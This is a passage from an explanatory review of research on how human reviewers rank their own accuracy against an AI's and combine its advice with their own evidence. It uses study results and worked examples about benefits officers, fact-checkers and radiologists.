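When the task was to recognise emotions in faces, however, participants did not rate the algorithm's confidence significantly differently from a person's. So people don't seem to apply a single opinion of AI to every kind of work. Reviewers who assess whether a claimant seems distressed may start from a different belief about AI than reviewers who check income records. An algorithm can also seem confident without being accurate, and participants did not rank themselves against it.

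Working with AI may also lower people's opinion of themselves. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which people were less sure of their answers, and changed them more often, when they thought their partner was a machine, though they performed no differently. A reviewer who reacts this way would rank themselves too low relative to the AI even if they judged its accuracy correctly.

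### From a general opinion to twelve individual cases

In *Believing vs. Achieving*, Spitzer and Holstein (2026) measured people's general beliefs about themselves and an AI, then their beliefs about both on individual cases. They recruited 240 US residents to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on age, education, occupation and working hours. The AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of questions, and it was right 77% of the time.

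Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of 60. The control group received no extra information. A second group saw how income varied with age, education and the other characteristics. A third saw how the AI's accuracy varied with those characteristics, and a fourth saw both. All participants then rated their own and the AI's general ability to do the task.

Next, each participant saw twelve cases. For each case, they rated from 0 to 100 how well suited they and the AI each were to solve it, then either classified it themselves or delegated it to the AI. They never saw the AI's answers or learned whether any decision was correct. Finally, they classified all twelve cases on their own. The table gives the average ratings, with the general ratings converted to the same scale. Its last column shows, in standard deviations, how much higher participants rated the AI on individual cases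 than in general.

| Information | Self, in general | AI, in general | Self, on the cases | AI, on the cases | Rise in AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 64.9 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 0.59 |
| Incomes | 79.8 | 71.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 | 0.45 |
| AI's accuracy | 73.6 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 0.19 |
| Both | 74.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 0.49 |

General beliefs did carry over to individual cases. In the control group, participants who rated themselves 10 points higher in general rated themselves about 5.5 points higher on individual cases. Those who rated the AI 10 points higher in general rated it 4.7 points higher on individual cases. This second difference fell to about 1 point among participants who had both kinds of information, while the difference for self-ratings did not change significantly in any group. Participants' ratings of the AI also varied less from case to case than their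 ratings of themselves, with an average standard deviation of 8.4 points compared with 11.6.

Spitzer and Holstein call this carry-over anchoring, meaning that later judgements stay close to an initial belief. But they measured general beliefs without changing them, so part of the link may exist because some people rate everything highly. Colombatto and Fleming's experiment with the two algorithms is stronger evidence of cause and effect, though it concerns how confident an algorithm seems, not how suitable it is for a case.

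The averages in the table fit the general-belief view less well. The control group rated themselves 7 points above the AI in general but level with it on the cases. The group with both kinds of information rated themselves nearly 3 points above the AI in general but nearly 7 points below it on the cases. If people applied their general ranking to each case, each group's gap would have been the same in both ratings.

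They changed mainly because participants rated the AI more highly on individual cases than in general, which Spitzer and Holstein call "AI optimism". In the control group, the increase was 9.8 points. Participants' ratings of themselves did not change significantly, so the increase is unlikely to come only from the switch between two rating scales. The term "optimism" is misleading because it suggests that participants overrated the AI, when it means only that they rated it higher than they had before. The control group's average rating of 74.7 on the cases does not look excessive for a system that was right 77% of the time, although a rating of suitability is not an estimate of accuracy.

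In the group that saw only the AI's accuracy, the increase shrank to 3.0 points and was no longer significant. Spitzer and Holstein conclude that this information eliminated the bias. But on individual cases, this group rated the AI almost the same as the control group did. Its general rating, given after seeing the accuracy information, was higher than the control group's (72.0 compared with 64.9). The information seems to have reduced the increase by improving people's general opinion of the AI, not by making them more cautious about particular cases. The effect may not be dependable, because the group that saw the same information alongside the income data still raised its rating by more than 8 points.

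Participants delegated less when they rated themselves higher on a case than they had in general, and more when they rated the AI higher. The resulting decisions were less accurate when participants rated themselves unusually highly, which suggests that they kept some cases they should have delegated. Higher ratings of the AI did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding has more information than these participants had, so the results for overrides could differ.

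### People expect AI to struggle with what they find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI to perform differently on easy and hard problems. If reputation were all that mattered, they would expect it to do equally well on both. The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. On average, the adults answered 67% correctly. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and its success was almost unrelated to how difficult people found the questions.

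The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how well ChatGPT would perform and 222 others to predict how well a randomly chosen person would. Each participant tried ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly. The researchers paid participants for accurate predictions. The table shows approximate results for the easiest and hardest questions. The actual figures for people come from sets of very easy and very hard questions that Dreyfuss and Raux used later in the experiment. The last row applies the misplacement measure to people in general.

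| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success of a person | 85% | 30% |
| Predicted success of ChatGPT | 90% | 65% |
| Actual success of people | 92% | 18% |
| Actual success of ChatGPT | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted lead of people over ChatGPT | −5 | −35 |
| Actual lead of people over ChatGPT | +12 | −62 |
| Misplacement | −17 | +27 |

Participants expected ChatGPT to do better than a person at every level of difficulty, which fits the general-belief view. They also expected it to do worse on questions that people find harder. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, they lowered their predictions by about 3 points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 points for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, the assumption that whatever makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for AI.

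Projection partly supports the difficulty view, because participants treated human difficulty as evidence about the AI. Difficulty affected predictions for ChatGPT less than predictions for other people, which could mean that people think AI is less sensitive to difficulty. It could also mean that they think ChatGPT is more capable, since we expect very capable people to have less trouble with hard questions. To check this, the researchers looked at the 10% of participants with the highest expectations of other people. Difficulty affected these participants' predictions for other people about as much as it affected predictions for ChatGPT, so a high opinion of AI probably explains much of the difference.

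The errors in the last row match neither view. Participants ranked people in general too low relative to ChatGPT on the easiest questions and too high on the hardest, the reverse of what the difficulty view predicts. They correctly expected ChatGPT's lead to be larger on hard questions, but underestimated how much larger because they wrongly assumed that difficulty would lower its accuracy too. If ChatGPT's accuracy had fallen with difficulty as they expected, most of this reversal would not have occurred.

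These figures are rough, and they combine the beliefs of two separate groups, neither of which rated itself against ChatGPT. If reviewers did see themselves this way and used an AI with a similar record, they would miss overrides on easy cases and make harmful ones on hard cases.

### How a single mistake can change the general belief

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people revise their opinion of an AI. Participants predicted the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard question, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then predicted again. The researchers estimate that failing a question people find very easy lowered predictions about 5 percentage points more than failing one they find very hard, and that solving a very hard question raised predictions about 13 points more than solving a very easy one. People reasonably judge each other this way, since someone who can't do simple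 sums probably can't do algebra. But ChatGPT's failures on easy questions were weak evidence of how it would do on hard ones.

Someone who reasons like this will struggle to conclude that an AI is better than people at one kind of work and worse at another. In a further experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

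When the researchers presented the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best policy. When they described the same AI as a "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. In an earlier sample of 309 people, who did not know which problems were at grade-school level and which at high-school level, the "black box" description also made participants less likely to choose the AI for both kinds, but no more likely to choose the best policy. Erlei and Gadiraju have studied similar carry-over between grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images.

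The last experiment took place outside the laboratory and used a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges, three with helpful answers and two in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. Half the participants saw misunderstandings that a reasonable person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when someone had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger ones, such as recommending a brand of baby food in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated both kinds of wrong answer equally useless.

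Participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange mistakes than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Yet the chatbot's answers were useful on the whole, and its strange mistakes were a poor guide to how often it would fail.

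A reviewer's general belief about AI may therefore depend heavily on which mistakes they notice. A benefits officer who admires the AI might see it misread a date that any clerk would have read correctly, and then stop trusting it on complicated payment records too. The officer would go from missing necessary overrides to making harmful ones on every kind of claim, even though the AI's accuracy had not changed.

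## The view that reviewers give their own evidence too much weight, whatever rank they give themselves

The third view holds that bad overrides happen because reviewers give too much weight to their own reading of a case when they combine it with the AI's recommendation. An officer who stops trusting the AI after one misread date overrides too often because of what they now believe about the AI. But an officer with an accurate opinion of both the AI and themselves could also override too often, if they trust their own reading of each claim more than it deserves.

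### How much weight the reviewer's own estimate deserves

Suppose the officer has to estimate claimants' weekly earnings from incomplete records. The officer's errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of €10, and the AI's have a standard deviation of €5. Neither guesses too high or too low on average. Their errors are independent, so knowing one's error doesn't help predict the other's. The AI is better, but the officer's estimate is still useful, because their errors will sometimes be in opposite directions and partly cancel out when the two estimates are combined.

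The best weight depends on the variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

weight on own estimate = AI's variance / (own variance + AI's variance)

This gives 25 / (100 + 25) = 0.2. If the officer thinks a claimant earns €320 and the AI estimates €300, the best combined estimate is €304. The officer's weight on advice should therefore be 0.8. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors, shows how good any other weight would be:

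mean squared error = weight² × own variance + (1 − weight)² × AI's variance

| What the officer does | Weight on own estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that their own errors are typically €10 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Thinks that their own errors are typically €6 | 0.41 | 25.50 |
| Thinks that they are as accurate as the AI | 0.50 | 31.25 |
| Uses only the AI's estimate | 0 | 25.00 |
| Uses only their own estimate | 1 | 100.00 |

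An officer who thinks their own estimate is as accurate as the AI's does worse than the AI alone. So does the officer who puts their own typical error at €6, even though this officer correctly believes that the AI is more accurate. Officers make the result worse than the AI's whenever they give their own estimate a weight above 0.4, which is twice the correct weight.

The €6 officer has still misjudged how far behind the AI they are, but the third view also covers officers who make no such mistake. An officer might correctly say that their errors over the past year were usually twice as large as the AI's. But on each new claim the details seem unusually clear, and the officer treats their estimate as if its typical error were €5. Their estimates can't all be that reliable, or their errors over the year would have been smaller. An employer who asked only about the year would find no misplacement,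 yet the officer would still give their own estimates too much weight.

### Preferring evidence one has gathered oneself

People seem to prefer their own evidence even when ability is irrelevant. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 292 adults in which partners drew balls from an urn. Participants gave their partner's information 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws. Drawing a ball takes no skill, so they had no reason to rank themselves higher, and they had seen the balls, so they had no reason to suspect a false report. The statistical evidence for this comparison is modest (p = 0.04), and the partner was a person, so applying the result to reviewers and an AI's evidence is an inference.

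This habit does more harm when the reviewer is less accurate. An officer with a typical error of €6 who weights both estimates equally has a mean squared error of 15.25, barely above the best possible 14.75. For an officer with a typical error of €10, equal weighting gives 31.25, while the best possible is 20. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports a similar difference among tournament chess players, who evaluated positions from past games and could revise their answers after seeing another player's. Weaker players tended to lose more by keeping their first evaluation when the advice was good, which is one reason good advice did not narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players.

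### Fact-checkers who were too sure of their own evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people combine their own evidence with an AI's. The August 2026 version reports an online experiment in two rounds. In the first, 1,501 people in the United States each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an estimate of the probability that it was true from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated at 80% were true. They made sure that participants understood this. Participants could search the web, which the AI could not, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20.

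Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI. But participants and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which was no help, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI.

A weak response to the AI could mean that people underrate it or that they overrate their own evidence, as with the professionals Logg and colleagues studied. The researchers separated the two causes using the second round, in which 2,000 other people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. In one arrangement, participants saw no prediction for individual statements, so their answers showed how informative their own evidence was. In another, they saw the AI's probability for each statement.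 The researchers worked out what someone who combined both sources correctly would have concluded, then checked how strongly participants' answers responded to each source.

Participants responded far too strongly to their own evidence and only slightly too weakly to the AI's. The researchers estimate that accuracy would have risen by 2.2 percentage points if participants had used both sources perfectly, by 1.7 points if they had corrected only their response to their own evidence, and by 0.1 points if they had corrected only their response to the AI. This error, called overprecision, also appeared in the first round, where 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true.

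The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it assumes that all participants combined evidence by the same rule. Participants also saw the AI's probability first, so we cannot tell which individual answers were harmful overrides. The researchers recorded probabilities, answers and effort, but not how participants ranked themselves against the AI. Participants responded to the AI's predictions about as strongly as they should have, which suggests, but does not establish, that they did not think badly of it.

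### Taking away the decisions that people handle badly

Agarwal and colleagues used the first round to work out who should decide which statements, then tested the answer in the second. Their recommended policy lets the AI decide alone when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and gives people the remaining statements along with the AI's probability. People can then no longer override the AI in the cases where they did so badly. The table compares this policy with the alternatives.

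| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three rough signals from the AI | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than leaving all of them to either, so both contributed. But showing people the AI's probability on their share added only 0.2 of a point, which could be due to chance. Where a person must make every decision, the best policy was to show them the AI's prediction. A rough signal such as "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true" would do about as well as an exact figure.

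The researchers also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, it classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. People who saw its probabilities and made every decision would get only 83.0% right if they responded as they had to GPT-4o's probabilities. The recommended policy would still leave 13.9% of the statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would beat the AI alone by only about 0.4 percentage points. These are predictions, since nobody in the experiment worked with the newer model. They suggest that giving one's own evidence too much weight reduces accuracy more as the AI improves.

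### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Professionals may make a different mistake by giving their own evidence too much weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

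The AI's predictions brought the radiologists' assessments 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they almost ruled out a condition, but reduced it when they were in the uncertain middle range.

Some of the radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI, which let the researchers estimate how strongly the radiologists responded to their own evidence and to the AI's. On a scale where 1 is the correct response, they scored 0.88 for their own evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. They therefore gave their own evidence too much weight only in comparison with the AI's, which they largely discounted. A simpler version of the same calculation gives the fact-checkers 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for the AI's.

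Both mistakes can lead to the same override. Suppose the benefits officer's own evidence suggests a 70% chance that a claimant is eligible, while the AI gives a 25% chance. Assume that half of all claimants are eligible and that the two sources are independent. The officer's odds are 7 to 3 in favour, and the AI's are 1 to 3. Multiplying them gives 7 to 9, or a 44% chance, so the officer should accept the AI's refusal. We represent someone who uses the sources as the fact-checkers or radiologists did by raising each set of odds to the power of the corresponding score.

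| How the officer combines the evidence | Power for own odds | Power for AI's odds | Resulting chance of eligibility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 1 | 1 | 44% | Accept the refusal |
| Like the fact-checkers | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62% | Override |
| Like the radiologists | 0.88 | 0.26 | 61% | Override |

A manager who saw only the override could not tell which mistake the officer had made. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Moehring said in an interview that radiologists learn from long experience how far to rely on their own readings (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two also differed in the task and the AI.

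The researchers had shown the radiologists evidence that an earlier version of the system matched or surpassed certified radiologists, and only 16% said in a final survey that they thought the AI was inaccurate. This favours the third view over the general-belief view, which holds that people give AI little weight because they think it is inaccurate. It does not settle the question, because a radiologist can consider an AI accurate and still think it less accurate than themselves. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or combined it sensibly but were mistaken about how the AI performs.

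### Counting the same evidence twice

Giving an AI too little weight does not explain why its uncertain predictions did harm, because someone who moves only part of the way towards a better answer still ends up closer to it. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that the officer and the AI in the earnings example use some of the same faulty records, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the officer's typical error is €10 and the AI's is €5, the officer's estimate now deserves no weight. An officer who knows both typical errors exactly, and so judges their standing relative to the AI correctly, will still give their own estimate a weight of 0.2 if they overlook the correlation. That weight would give a mean squared error of 20 if the errors were uncorrelated,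 but here it gives 28, which is worse than the 25 the AI would achieve alone.

When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' average estimate rose, although correctly combining the prediction with their own reading would have lowered it. A radiologist who has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray might take a middling prediction as further evidence of disease, when the prediction is based on the same shadow and implies a lower risk than the radiologist had assumed.

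Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out mathematically when this kind of double counting outweighs the benefit of an AI's advice. This depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, the advice helps despite the double counting. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a much better one improves them. If it is large, the best decisions always come from either the person alone or the AI alone. In this model, as the AI improves, it eventually becomes best to let it decide alone, unless people also learn to use its advice better.

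### Using the same weight with and without private information

An officer's own estimate of a claim is most valuable when the officer has information the AI lacks, and adds little when the officer has only read the same records. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, *Management Science*) found that people tend to ignore this difference. They average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weight every time, which the researchers call naive advice weighting.

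Suppose the AI estimates that two claimants each earn €300 a week, and the officer always gives their own estimate a weight of 0.4. For the first claimant, the officer has the same records as the AI and estimates €320, but the AI is correct. For the second, the officer knows, as the AI does not, that the claimant has left a job that paid €100 a week, and correctly estimates €200. The weighted average for the first claimant is €308, which is €8 too high because the officer follows the AI too little. For the second it is €260, which is €60 too high because the officer follows the AI far too much. A different constant weight would reduce one error but increase the other.

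In the first of three experiments, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Naive advice weighting increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced error by 25%, because people could better judge when to depart from the algorithm's prediction. In the third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%. An officer who followed that advice would start from the AI's €300 and subtract €100 for the lost job.

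*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people directly for such an adjustment instead of a complete forecast. It proves, for a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. An officer who only has to estimate the effect of the lost job has fewer chances to misread the rest of the file.

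Listing the algorithm's features helped people, which suggests that misjudging their ability relative to the algorithm is not the whole problem. The list shows which facts the algorithm lacks, but not who is more accurate overall. But naive advice weighting also fits the general-belief view, because someone who relies on an AI's reputation would give its advice the same weight in every case. It does contradict the claim that people always give their own evidence too much weight, because they gave it too little when it was most valuable.

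Radiologists can also give their own evidence too little weight. According to *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, clinical history improved radiologists' assessments most where it was most informative, but only when they worked without an AI. When they also saw the AI's predictions, they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI. Some of this is reasonable, because the history adds less when the X-ray has been read precisely. But the history lost about 2.6 times as much of its value as that would justify.

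The fact-checkers gave their own evidence too much weight, even though they could search the web and the AI could not, and their judgements were only weakly correlated with its predictions (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). This result doesn't fit a rule that people overweight evidence they share with an AI and underweight evidence that only they have.

### Opposite predictions for hard cases

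Moore and Healy's results suggest that people are most overconfident in their individual answers when the questions are hard. On the hard quizzes, their students in effect gave each answer a 15% chance of being right, when the true figure was 7%. On the easy quizzes, they gave each answer an 86% chance, when the true figure was 89%. A reviewer who makes the same error and acts on it would override too often on hard cases. The difficulty view instead predicts that reviewers override too seldom on hard cases, because they underplace themselves.

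The same students underplaced themselves on hard quizzes, but they never had to choose between their own answers and the other person's, as a reviewer must. In the earlier example of 20 difficult claims, the officer believed that they had got 11 right (55%) and the AI 16 (80%). But when the two disagree about whether to grant a claim, exactly one of them is right, so 55% and 80% can't both be their chances of being right on that claim. The officer will override if they consider only their own answer, which seems more likely right than wrong, but will accept the recommendation if they compare the two figures.

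The experiments with AI do not settle which of these happens. The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight when its probability was near 0 or 100%, but people found those statements only slightly easier than the rest. With the AI's predictions, the radiologists did better on cases where they had been uncertain without it, and worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong. If their uncertainty is a sign of difficulty, they made some use of the AI on hard cases, but they may still have given it too little weight.

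Both predictions could hold for the same reviewer. An officer might sincerely tell a manager that the AI is far better at difficult claims, then override it on a particular one because their own reading seems convincing. A manager who surveyed how reviewers rank themselves would then expect too few overrides on difficult claims, when there were actually too many.

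## Whether the easy–hard pattern appears when the comparison is with an AI

Reviewers will rank themselves too low on hard cases only if they judge an AI much as students judge a fellow quiz taker. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* comes close to testing this, because its participants compared themselves with either an AI or another person on the same questions.

### Trivia players who compared themselves with an AI

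In January 2023, 203 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, half of the participants estimated their own score and an AI system's, while the rest estimated their own score and that of a person who had taken the same quiz earlier. A third of the participants never learned any actual scores, and the others saw both after each set.

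The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to the people's. They picked the five best and five worst scorers from a pilot with 34 participants, then looked for language models that were about as accurate on each topic. In art history, for example, the strong scorers got 75.4% right and the matching model got 77.1%. Averaged over the four topics, the strong people and the strong AI both got about 78% right, and the weak people and the weak AI about 44%.

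The 67 participants who received no feedback had little besides their own performance and opinions to judge by. On average, they placed the AI 3.0 points (out of 12) above themselves and another person 0.8 points above. Measuring misplacement requires subtracting the actual difference in scores, which the researchers did not do here, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. The strong AI scored about 1 point higher than the average participant, and the weak AI scored about 3 points lower. Someone who believed the AI was 3 points ahead would therefore have underplaced themselves by about 2 points against the strong AI and 6 against the weak one.

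Participants' estimates also followed the easy–hard pattern. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they expected the other party to have done better, and when they thought they had done well, they expected the other party to have done slightly worse. Their estimates of another person's score fell when they thought they had done badly, but their estimates of an AI's score stayed about the same. They therefore placed themselves further behind an AI than behind a person after a set that seemed to go badly. The researchers suggest that people's tendency to rank themselves low on difficult tasks may be especially pronounced when the comparison is with an AI.

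However, this analysis used participants' estimates of their own scores as a proxy for difficulty. A participant who gave themselves 3 out of 12 on video games may have had an easy set on a subject they knew nothing about. The scale also pushes answers towards the same pattern, since someone who gives themselves 12 can't put anyone higher and someone who gives themselves 0 can't put anyone lower. The researchers paid bonuses only for accurate estimates of the other party's score, so participants had no financial reason to estimate their own carefully.

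The researchers also used AI models that are now out of date, versions of GPT-3 and of UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model. People have had almost four years since then to change their minds about AI. Matching the AI to people topic by topic also made it weak on the topics where those people were weak. By contrast, Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT's accuracy hardly depended on what people found difficult.

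Feedback corrected some of these beliefs. Participants who saw the scores revised their estimates of the other party quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still estimated the strong AI's score at about 0.6 points above that of an equally accurate person, and the weak AI's at about 0.2 points above. They also never fully learned which topics the other party was good at, and kept their estimates for each topic too close to that party's overall average.

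Feedback corrected their estimates of themselves even less. Participants paired with a weak partner, whether human or AI, outscored it by about 3 points per set. They saw both scores every time, yet at the end they still expected to do only about as well as their partner, so they underplaced themselves by about 3 points. This happened with human partners too, so a high opinion of AI can't be the whole explanation.

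### A fixed opinion of AI makes the pattern steeper

If people expect an AI to score about the same however hard the task is, difficulty will affect how they rank themselves against it more than how they rank themselves against another person. The ten-question quizzes used earlier to explain Moore and Healy's model show why. A person who felt they got 9 on the easy quiz estimated another person's score at 6.33, and a person who felt they got 1 on the hard quiz estimated it at 3.67. Suppose they also believe that an AI would get 8 on any quiz. The table illustrates this case and is not a published model.

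| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of own score | 7.67 | 2.33 | −5.33 |
| Estimate of another person's score | 6.33 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| Estimate of the AI's score | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Believed lead over another person | +1.33 | −1.33 | −2.67 |
| Believed lead over the AI | −0.33 | −5.67 | −5.33 |

On the hard quiz, the person lowers their estimate of themselves by 5.33 points and their estimate of another person by half as much. They don't lower their estimate of the AI at all, so the lead they think they have over it falls twice as far as their lead over a person. They also don't think they are ahead of the AI on the easy quiz, as they did with another person. If they expected the AI to get 7 instead of 8, they would think they were 0.67 ahead on the easy quiz and 4.67 behind on the hard one, which looks more like the trivia players' answers.

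This makes it harder to tell the difficulty view from the general-belief view. The admirer of AI in the earlier example believed that the AI outperformed them by five claims on any batch, so difficulty did not affect how they ranked themselves. But someone who believes that the AI always gets the same score will rank themselves lower on hard claims, as the difficulty view predicts, even though the cause is a general belief about AI. An employer who found that reviewers ranked themselves lower on hard claims would not know which view was right.

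The trivia players may not have thought of the AI's score as completely fixed. The researchers compared several statistical models of how players judged other people and the AI. One assumed that players expected the other party to find the same sets difficult as they did, but to differ from them in ability. Another assumed that players judged the other party without reference to themselves. Among players who received feedback, the first model better predicted estimates of other people, and the second better predicted estimates of the AI. Without feedback, the first model was slightly better even for the AI.

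People who know nothing about an AI's record may assume that what is hard for them is somewhat hard for the AI too, as Dreyfuss and Raux found. In the example, the person would then lower their estimate of the AI's score on the hard quiz. If they lowered it by less than 2.67 points, difficulty would still affect their ranking against the AI more than their ranking against another person.

### Reliance on advice when tasks get harder

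If reviewers rank themselves lower on hard cases, they should also follow the AI more on those cases. In three preregistered online experiments with about 1,500 participants in total, people estimated the size of a crowd in a photograph, received advice and could revise their estimate. The researchers described the advice as coming from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, weight on advice was about 0.15 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones, averaged over both kinds of advice. This gap between hard and easy photographs was about 0.04 larger when people thought the advice came from an algorithm, and the other two experiments produced almost the same figure.

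The result fits the idea that people feel less able relative to an AI when a task is hard, but most of the effect had nothing to do with AI. Giving more weight to advice on hard photographs was also sensible, because in the first two experiments the advice was always the true number and people's own guesses were less accurate on those photographs. Other research had found that difficulty did not affect people's preference for algorithms, or that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder.

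*Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (Gino and Moore, 2007) reported that people gave more weight to advice from others on hard tasks than on easy ones, but this result is now in doubt and should not count as support for the difficulty view. Don Moore, who also co-wrote the Moore and Healy and Moore and Small studies, commented on the paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers. In a statement last updated in November 2024, Moore wrote that a replication had failed to confirm the results and was uncertain whether the paper's claims were true. Moore believes that Gino collected, entered and analysed the data, and reports never having had access to the raw data.

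People don't always defer to an AI on tasks they are bad at. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied lie detection, in which lay people do no better than chance. Each of the 373 participants judged ten written statements about events such as car accidents, after seeing the verdict of a fictitious AI that was either 54% or 89% accurate. Participants followed the more accurate AI more closely. But the more confident the AI was in a verdict, the more they departed from it, especially when it classified a statement as a lie. Their involvement either worsened the AI's results or had no effect. Loconte and colleagues found that this was partly because participants overestimated their ability to detect lies, although people may also be reluctant to accuse someone of lying.

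Overestimation on a hard task fits Moore and Healy's theory, but the theory also predicts underplacement, which would make people more willing to accept advice. Lie detection may differ because it is hard without feeling hard. A student who can't answer any quiz questions knows it, whereas someone who believes a liar may never find out. In Moore and Healy's model, people rank themselves low because they feel they did badly, so a task they fail without noticing should not have this effect. A benefits officer who rarely learns which decisions were wrong could be in the same position.

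### Using AI for tasks that are quicker without it

Letting people choose whether to use an AI is another way to see how they compare themselves with it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave US adults short tasks, such as adding numbers or naming Olympic medallists, and let them ask a chatbot for help. A separate group only said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. On the easier versions, this second group said they would use AI 20% of the time, but those who did the tasks used it 38% of the time. On the harder versions, the figures were 46% and 57%.

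The preferences fit the difficulty view, since people who think they are better than an AI at easy tasks should want to do those tasks alone. Actual use fits it less well, because participants turned to AI on easy tasks almost twice as often as the other group had predicted. But using a chatbot does not mean someone thinks it is more accurate, since some participants used it only to check an answer or out of curiosity.

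Yu and colleagues also compared how long people expected the tasks to take with how long the tasks actually took. The predictions and the actual times came mostly from different people.

| | Expected time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by using AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed almost correctly, so nearly all of the error came from expecting too much of the AI. They expected much less help from another participant, saving only about 11 seconds, even though that person was described as highly intelligent.

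People overestimated the time AI saved on both the easier and the harder versions, as the general-belief view predicts. On the easier versions, they took longer with AI (70 seconds) than without it (60 seconds). Experience with AI did not correct the belief. Participants who had done the first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

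These results concern speed and effort, so they don't show how accurate people thought they were compared with the AI. A reviewer could overestimate an AI's speed and still judge its accuracy correctly. The tasks were also short, and even the harder ones took less than five minutes.

### When a low ranking is correct

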